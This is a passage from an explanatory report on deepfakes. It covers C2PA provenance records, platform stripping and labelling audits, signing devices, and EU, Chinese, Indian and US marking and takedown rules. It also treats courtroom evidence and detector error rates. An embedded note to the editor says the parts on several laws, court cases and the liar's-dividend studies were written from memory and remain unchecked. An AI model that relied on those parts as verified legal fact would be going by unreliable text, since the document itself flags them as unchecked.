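They conclude that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism or legal evidence. Most of these faults lie in how the tools use the cryptography, so C2PA and software developers can fix them. Version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the team's suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the rest. Devices may be harder to secure. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) presents an AI-generated image that passed as an unedited photo from Google's Pixel camera app, which holds C2PA's highest security rating.

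### What platforms do with the records

Removing a record is much easier than forging one, and according to C2PA's security guidance, the standard does not protect against complete removal. Users can also remove a record by accident. The Decoder found that a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its record when saved with the download button but lost it when saved through the browser's menu.

Social media platforms have removed records on a much larger scale. Reporters for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) checked that a Sora clip had its credentials, then posted it with default settings. The news site Indicator ran a larger audit of whether platforms label AI content by any method. Young and colleagues compared how platforms display the credentials of a single AI image.

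| Test | Material posted | Platforms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 video | 8 | None kept the record; only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic |
| Indicator, before summer 2026 | 516 posts with images or videos | 5 | 169 posts (33%) correctly labelled |
| Young and colleagues, February 2026 | 1 image | 5 | LinkedIn showed the credentials automatically; the labels on the other four followed the uploader's own disclosure |

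The Post tested only one clip, but stripping of the signed records is probably automatic and the same for every ordinary upload, so the result is stronger evidence than one clip would usually be. YouTube put its notice in the video's description, where viewers had to click to see it. Google, Meta and Microsoft, all among the companies tested, helped to run the standard through seats on C2PA's steering committee.

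Indicator's audit is better evidence of how often labelling fails. Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally, so a missing label doesn't show that the platform lacked the information.

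Young and colleagues' comparison doesn't show whether the other four platforms would have labelled the image if the uploader had said nothing about it, as a forger would.

### Which devices and generators sign in late 2026

Signing began with expensive cameras. In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to offer it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Young and colleagues also list Canon's EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that Sony has recently opened its service to individual photographers, who need a licence.

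Support for signing video lags behind support for signing still images. As of December 2026, Sony's service for individual photographers covers only still images, so it can't show where a filmed interview came from, and that is the kind of recording a lip-sync deepfake imitates. Some camcorders sign their footage, and version 2.3 of the standard added support for live streams.

Phones matter more because most witnesses film with them. Google's Pixel 10 supported C2PA in 2025. Apple followed in September 2026 with Reference Image on the iPhone 18 Pro, which uses Apple's own system instead of C2PA. The phone signs the raw sensor data, and Apple's servers then develop the photo and add Apple's signature. The feature is optional and works only with the main camera, according to The News International's *Apple says iPhone 18 Pro's camera beats Android security* (2026). Software that checks only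 C2PA records can't use Apple's signatures.

Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS began building similar tools 15 years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomes the feature but says it leaves questions unanswered.

Several commercial image generators attach C2PA records to their images, and Sora's app attached them to its videos. The version of Sora for software developers did not, according to the Post. People who run open generators on their own computers can leave the records out, as they can with watermarks.

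Nobody appears to have published the share of new recordings that carry a valid record. The share is probably small, since Young and colleagues expected in January 2026 that most files they checked would have no usable provenance until the standard was more widely used.

### Restoring a lost record

If the signer keeps a copy of the record in an online database, someone can find that copy after a platform strips the record from the file. A watermark in the picture can carry an identification number that points to the stored copy. Software can also search the database without changing the picture, by computing a fingerprint, which is a short description of the content, and looking for similar ones. Because two different files can have similar fingerprints, C2PA recommends that a person review any match.

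Once the record is found, the file still has to match the hash inside it. If a platform removed the record but left the picture data alone, the hash matches and the restored record is as good as the original. If the platform also compressed the video, as platforms usually do, the hash no longer matches. The watermark may well survive, but the software can't distinguish harmless compression from an edit to the speaker's mouth.

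Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from the attached record, the watermark and the fingerprint, and only 20 gave high confidence. In 16 of those, the attached record was still valid, so there was nothing to restore. In the other four, a watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint alone never gave high confidence. These are counts of logical possibilities, so they don't mean that a third of real files would pass.

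One proposal is to show the results of weaker matches only to investigators, not to the public. An investigator who finds the stored record of a compressed clip could compare the record's thumbnail with the clip or ask the signer for the original. Investigators also have to allow for deliberately false matches, since *Authenticated Contradictions* cites research in which specially made content matched another file's legitimate record.

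### Privacy and unsigned recordings

A record of who filmed something, and where and when they did, can endanger them. One concern Kaye and Dixon (2025) raise in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* is that the records give others new data to store and use.

C2PA says that its core standard identifies devices and software, not people, and that adding a name is optional. In its explainer, it gives the example of someone who films police violence and sends the footage to a human rights group, which removes the identifying details and signs the edited version. The viewer then has to trust the group instead of the unnamed witness. Anonymity in Apple's system depends on Apple's servers, which critics quoted by InfoQ object to.

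The C2PA standard also gives up some security to protect privacy. It makes revocation checks optional because an online check can reveal which certificate a viewer is looking up, and it lets devices leave the location outside the hash so that people can delete it later. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that neither compromise was necessary. Software could download a complete list of revoked certificates without revealing which one the viewer was checking, and an extra signature could cover the location separately.

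People may also stop believing true recordings that have no signature. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that nothing deters people from stripping a record unless viewers treat its absence as suspicious. That suspicion makes sense only if nearly all real media is signed. C2PA doesn't want two classes of media, but in its explainer it answers "Maybe" when asked whether to distrust files without credentials.

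An invented example shows how the problem grows with adoption. Suppose half the clips that reach a newsroom are fake, no fake has a valid camera record, and a share $q$ of real clips does. The chance that an unsigned clip is fake is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5+0.5\,(1-q)}$$

If half the clips a newsroom receives are fake, no fakes are signed and 10% of real clips are signed, an unsigned clip has a 53% chance of being fake, so a missing record is almost no evidence of fakery. If 90% of real clips are signed, the chance rises to 91%. The newsroom would then be right to doubt unsigned clips in general, but the real ones among them would come from people with old phones, cheap cameras or good reasons to leave no record.

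Young and colleagues recognise this danger, particularly for ordinary people who film atrocities. They suggest teaching the public what a missing record means and making secure signing available on more devices, including where internet access is poor. Secure signing without a connection will require better hardware, because the recording has to be signed on the device itself, where signatures are currently easiest to fake.

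## What laws, platforms and courts can ask of detection and labelling

Watermarks and signed records help only if companies add them and platforms keep them, and governments have begun to make both compulsory. Some laws require developers to mark their generators' output, and others require platforms to label or remove files. Courts have separate rules for deciding whether a recording is genuine. Few of these rules depend on a detector that can recognise an unmarked fake.

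| Rule | Main duty | Start date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Developers mark output and make it detectable | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional users disclose deepfakes | August 2, 2026 | Same |
| California AI Transparency Act | Large developers mark images, video and audio | August 2, 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
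| China's labelling measures | Developers add visible and hidden labels, and platforms check for them | September 1, 2025 | Set by other laws |
| India's amended IT rules | Platforms label synthetic media and check users' declarations | February 20, 2026 | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms remove intimate images posted without consent | May 19, 2026 | Civil penalties, and prison for people who publish the images |
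| Proposed US Rule of Evidence 707 | Courts test machine output as they test expert testimony | Not in force | – |

### Marking rules in the EU, California and China

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a generator and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. Providers must mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial, with lighter requirements for satire and art. Someone who uses a generator for personal, non-professional purposes doesn't count as a deployer under the Act. A teenager who makes a fake of a classmate therefore has no duty under Article 50 to label it, although the generator's provider must still mark it.

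The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers with systems already on the market four extra months to start marking. That period ended on December 2. Deployers got no extension, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, points out. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, nobody has to retroactively label content published before the rules applied. For large companies, the maximum fine is the higher of the two amounts in the table, and for smaller ones it is the lower. The EU's AI Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover on companies it supervises directly, to force them to correct a breach.

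The Act requires marking that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out specific steps for meeting this requirement. A provider that follows the code adds both signed metadata and an invisible watermark to video, images and audio, since neither meets all four requirements alone. The provider also supplies a free tool for detecting its own marks. The marks should survive compression, cropping and filming from a screen, and the provider has to test them against deliberate removal and copying.

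The code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-positive rate. Until the field agrees on benchmarks, providers test their systems against their own benchmarks and can choose whether to involve independent experts. Two companies could therefore both report that their marks are robust after tests of very different difficulty. Regulators can review the results but will find them hard to compare.

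The code is voluntary, and following it doesn't prove compliance with the Act. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a guide to the code, says that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. According to the Commission, 95 organisations had signed the provider section by September 2026, including Google, OpenAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs. ByteDance and Kuaishou, which make Seedance and Kling, were not on the list. They still have to obey Article 50 if they offer those generators in the EU.

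Users of open generators can skip the watermark, and providers that sign the code only have to advise them in the documentation not to remove metadata. If someone strips a well-made mark and the fake spreads on a social network, it is unclear how the law would divide liability between the provider, the platform and whoever removed the mark, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata.

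California is stricter with platforms. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and supply a free detection tool. AB 853, signed in October 2025, delayed the start date from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms and device makers. From January 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must offer buyers the option of recording provenance data. If platforms comply, the 2027 rule would address the stripping that The Washington Post found in its upload test.

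China's measures already give platforms a procedure for files without marks. A platform first checks the metadata for a hidden label and, if it finds one, tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares the content as generated, the platform says that it may be. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform detects other traces of generation, it labels the content as "suspected". The wording becomes weaker as the evidence does, which suits a detector that is often wrong, but a "suspected" label on a real video can still harm the person who filmed it.

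### Platforms that must check or remove

India requires large social media platforms to ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer with technical measures, and label what turns out to be synthetic. A platform that knowingly allows unlabelled synthetic content can lose its protection from liability for what users post. The rules, which took effect in February 2026, also cut the time for obeying a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three.

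A check of this kind has to work on unmarked files, since a dishonest uploader will choose or make a file without marks. Because fakes are rare, even a low false-positive rate would affect many real clips. At a rate of 1%, a platform that checked ten million real clips a day would wrongly label 100,000 of them. At that setting, the detectors tested on newer generators would also miss many fakes. The platform's legal risk comes mainly from missed fakes, which gives it a reason to accept more false alarms. A regulator could reduce that incentive by asking for both the false-positive rate and the share of fakes missed.

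Under the US Take It Down Act, platforms don't need to know whether an intimate image is real or fake, because the removal duty covers both real photographs and realistic fakes. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request from the person shown, if that person did not consent to its publication. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the removal duty. People who publish such images can face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

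The European Union has addressed the same harm by regulating the tools. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images, if its provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it. A regulator can establish this by testing the system, without tracing any particular image back to it.

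### Undisclosed AI in the 2026 midterm campaign

The US had no general duty to disclose AI use in political ads during the 2026 congressional campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) counted at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by September 4. By mid-October the count had passed 220, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), and most of the ads did not tell voters about the AI.

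The count includes ads that were only enhanced with AI, so not all of these ads were deepfakes, and not all were illegal. Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal law regulates AI in political advertising. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws. Calculating a compliance rate would require checking each ad against the law of the state where it ran.

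The true share of undisclosed ads could be higher than the counted share, because ads with an AI disclosure are easier to find than convincing ads without one. Better generators would make any undercount worse.

Indicator's audit of platforms found correct labels on a third of AI posts, but it predates the EU and California duties taking effect, so it mostly measured what companies did voluntarily. Repeating it in 2027 with the same kinds of posts would show whether the new laws have changed anything.

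### Recordings as evidence

A US federal court currently admits a recording if there is enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party offering it claims. Testimony from a witness who knows the speaker and recognises the voice can be enough. This standard dates from a time when imitating someone's voice took skill, but a witness can now honestly mistake a cloned voice for the speaker's.

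Judges can still catch poor fakes. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing case, a judge concluded in September 2025 that a video of a supposed witness was a deepfake and dismissed the case. The judge relied on visible faults in the video and inconsistencies in its metadata, which a more careful forger with a newer generator might have avoided.

The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has considered two changes. It published one of them, proposed Rule 707, for comment in August 2025. The rule would apply to machine output that a party offers without an expert witness. Like expert testimony, this output would have to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule would cover a detector's verdict submitted as a printout, but it would do little about a deepfake offered as an ordinary recording. It could not take effect before December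 2027, because the Supreme Court and Congress also have a role in approving rules.

The committee also drafted a rule on suspected deepfakes, 901(c), but held it back from publication. Someone who challenged a recording as AI-generated would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. If they did, the other side would have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic. The first step is meant to stop a party from forcing the other side to prove that every genuine recording is authentic merely by calling it a deepfake. But it also burdens the victim of a good fake, who may have only a denial and a detector result showing no sign of fabrication.

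How much a detector's verdict should count depends on two error rates. A flag multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by

$$\frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

and a clean result multiplies them by

$$\frac{1-\text{detection rate}}{1-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

Suppose a detector caught 90% of fakes in its developer's tests and flagged 1% of real clips. Two years later, on a newer generator and clips that a messaging app has compressed, it catches 45% and flags 5%. These figures are invented, but changes of this size are well within what researchers have measured. If the odds start out even, the results mean the following:

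| Detector's result | Chance of a fake, using the old error rates | Chance of a fake, using the current error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the recording | 98.9% | 90.0% |
| Finds nothing | 9.2% | 36.7% |

The flag is still fairly informative, but the clean result has lost most of its value as evidence. An expert who quoted the old figures would overstate the strength of both, and would mislead the court most when using a clean result to vouch for a recording.

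### Accuracy claims and independent tests

A detector's reported accuracy therefore needs a date and a list of the generators tested. SpeechForensics scored 99.0% on FakeAVCeleb and 49.3% on LatentSync with authentic speech. A vendor who advertised only the first figure would be accurate about fakes from 2020 but would omit the much lower score on LatentSync. A usable claim would name the detector's version and threshold, the generators and their release dates, the source of the real clips, and how the testers compressed them. It would also give both error rates at that threshold.

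Consumer law already covers misleading claims about a detector's accuracy. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. It was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, because the company had trained it mainly on academic writing. The order requires Workado to have evidence for its accuracy claims. The same reasoning could also apply to deepfake detectors, but the case relied on testing by someone outside the company.

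Outside tests also have to be large enough. If a detector with a true false-positive rate of $p$ checks $n$ unrelated real clips, the chance that it flags none of them is $(1-p)^n$. To conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, a tester who sees no false alarms needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

A claim of 1% needs 299 clips to support it, and a claim of 0.1% needs 2,995. The 36 real clips in the Sora 2 test are too few to support either claim, however well a detector did on them. The clips must also resemble the ones people will check, so a court dealing with phone footage learns little from a perfect score on studio interviews.

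Repeating the tests matters more than making any one of them very large. The AI Office plans to review the EU code at least every two years. Eight of the 11 video methods in BabelFake came out in 2025 or 2026, so a test set chosen at one review could be badly out of date by the next. A better schedule would add each major generator to the test set within weeks of its release and leave the detector unchanged, which would also show how long a detector update stays effective.

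The tester would need to keep some of the fakes private, since developers would otherwise train on them and the scores would no longer predict performance on new fakes. But outsiders could not then check the private fakes for shortcuts like the opening silence in FakeAVCeleb. Publishing each batch after a year and replacing it with a new one seems a reasonable compromise.

The EU code doesn't solve this problem for detectors of unmarked fakes. Bontcheva and colleagues make such detectors optional because they "were not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements. That judgement matches results such as those on BabelFake.

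[Note for the editor: no supplied page covers the California, Chinese, Indian and US federal rules, the Workado and court cases, or the liar's dividend experiments and the California ruling below. I wrote those from memory, so check them, including their December 2026 status, against official texts before publication.]

### Who should be able to use a detector

The code sets different access rules for tools that read marks and tools that judge unmarked media. If the public may see a generator's output, they must be able to check it for marks. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers get unlimited free checks. Providers may restrict tools that detect unmarked fakes to verified experts.

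Wide access to detection tools helps the people who first see a fake, who are rarely experts. But forgers can test their work on a public detector or watermark reader, and if verified accounts allowed unlimited checks, forgers would have a reason to steal them.

Restricting access to a detector prevents outsiders from discovering that it has stopped working. A sensible arrangement would let the public submit single files, give vetted testers bulk access, and keep the weights private. Courts need more access than this, because the opposing party must be able to examine the method.

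Fact-checkers also have to know which tool to try. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says fact-checkers currently upload images by hand to each provider's system. Under the code, providers must make their watermark readers work together by February 2, 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists the options, which include a shared detection service and a public "signpost" in the file that shows which reader to use.

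The code also requires providers to supply, on request, a signed record of each check that includes the time and a hash of the file. A court could use this record to confirm which file someone tested, but would still need the error rates.

### The liar's dividend

People caught on a genuine recording can claim it is a deepfake, and the benefit they gain is called the liar's dividend. Gazis and colleagues distinguish this from a slower effect, in which the public becomes more willing to doubt all recordings, whether or not anyone has a motive to lie.

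Lawyers have already tried to cast doubt on recordings by citing deepfakes. In 2023, during a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers declined to confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk were genuine, saying that he was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge rejected this reasoning.

The best experimental evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), in which Schiff, Schiff and Bueno showed over 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politicians. Claiming that the story was false raised support for the politician when the report was in writing, but had little effect when it was on video.

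That is reassuring, but the experiments predate Veo 3 and Sora 2. People who have since been fooled by a video may find the excuse more believable. Repeating the video experiment would be fairly cheap and would show whether the protection still holds.

Weak detectors make the excuse easier to sustain, because a liar can cite a false alarm, and a clean result does little to rebut the claim, as the 36.7% in the earlier example shows. An original file with a valid signature, or a second recording from another phone, is much better evidence.

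### Marking, detection or conduct

Mandatory marking doesn't depend on flaws in a generator's output. It puts the cost on the companies that profit from generators, and it covers the casual users who make most fakes with popular services. But determined forgers will use an unmarked generator, and viewers may trust their fakes more because other fakes carry labels. This is a good reason not to treat a missing mark as proof of authenticity, but a weaker reason to abandon marking, since a missing mark becomes more informative when the law covers more generators.

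The case for public funding of detection is that detectors are the only one of these tools that can examine a file whose maker refused to cooperate, and that retraining recovers accuracy when developers have samples of the new fakes. The money would be best spent on those samples, fresh real recordings and independent tests, which no single vendor has much reason to share. But the spending would have to continue indefinitely, and published detectors can help train the next generators. If a government pays for a detector only once and writes it into a rule, the rule will soon stop working.

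Rules that regulate conduct don't become obsolete as generators improve. Phone fraud is illegal even if the cloned voice is perfect, and sharing an intimate image can violate someone's consent whether the image is real or generated. But enforcing these rules means finding the offender, who may be anonymous or abroad, and requiring platforms to remove content quickly invites false complaints against lawful posts. Political speech is even harder to regulate. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down California's ban on deceptive election deepfakes for violating free speech.

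Some harms also depend on whether the recording is genuine. A candidate shown admitting to a bribe can't win by citing a lack of consent, because a genuine recording would be legitimate news. The candidate has to show the conversation never happened, using witnesses, phone records, the original file if there is one, and perhaps a recently tested detector.
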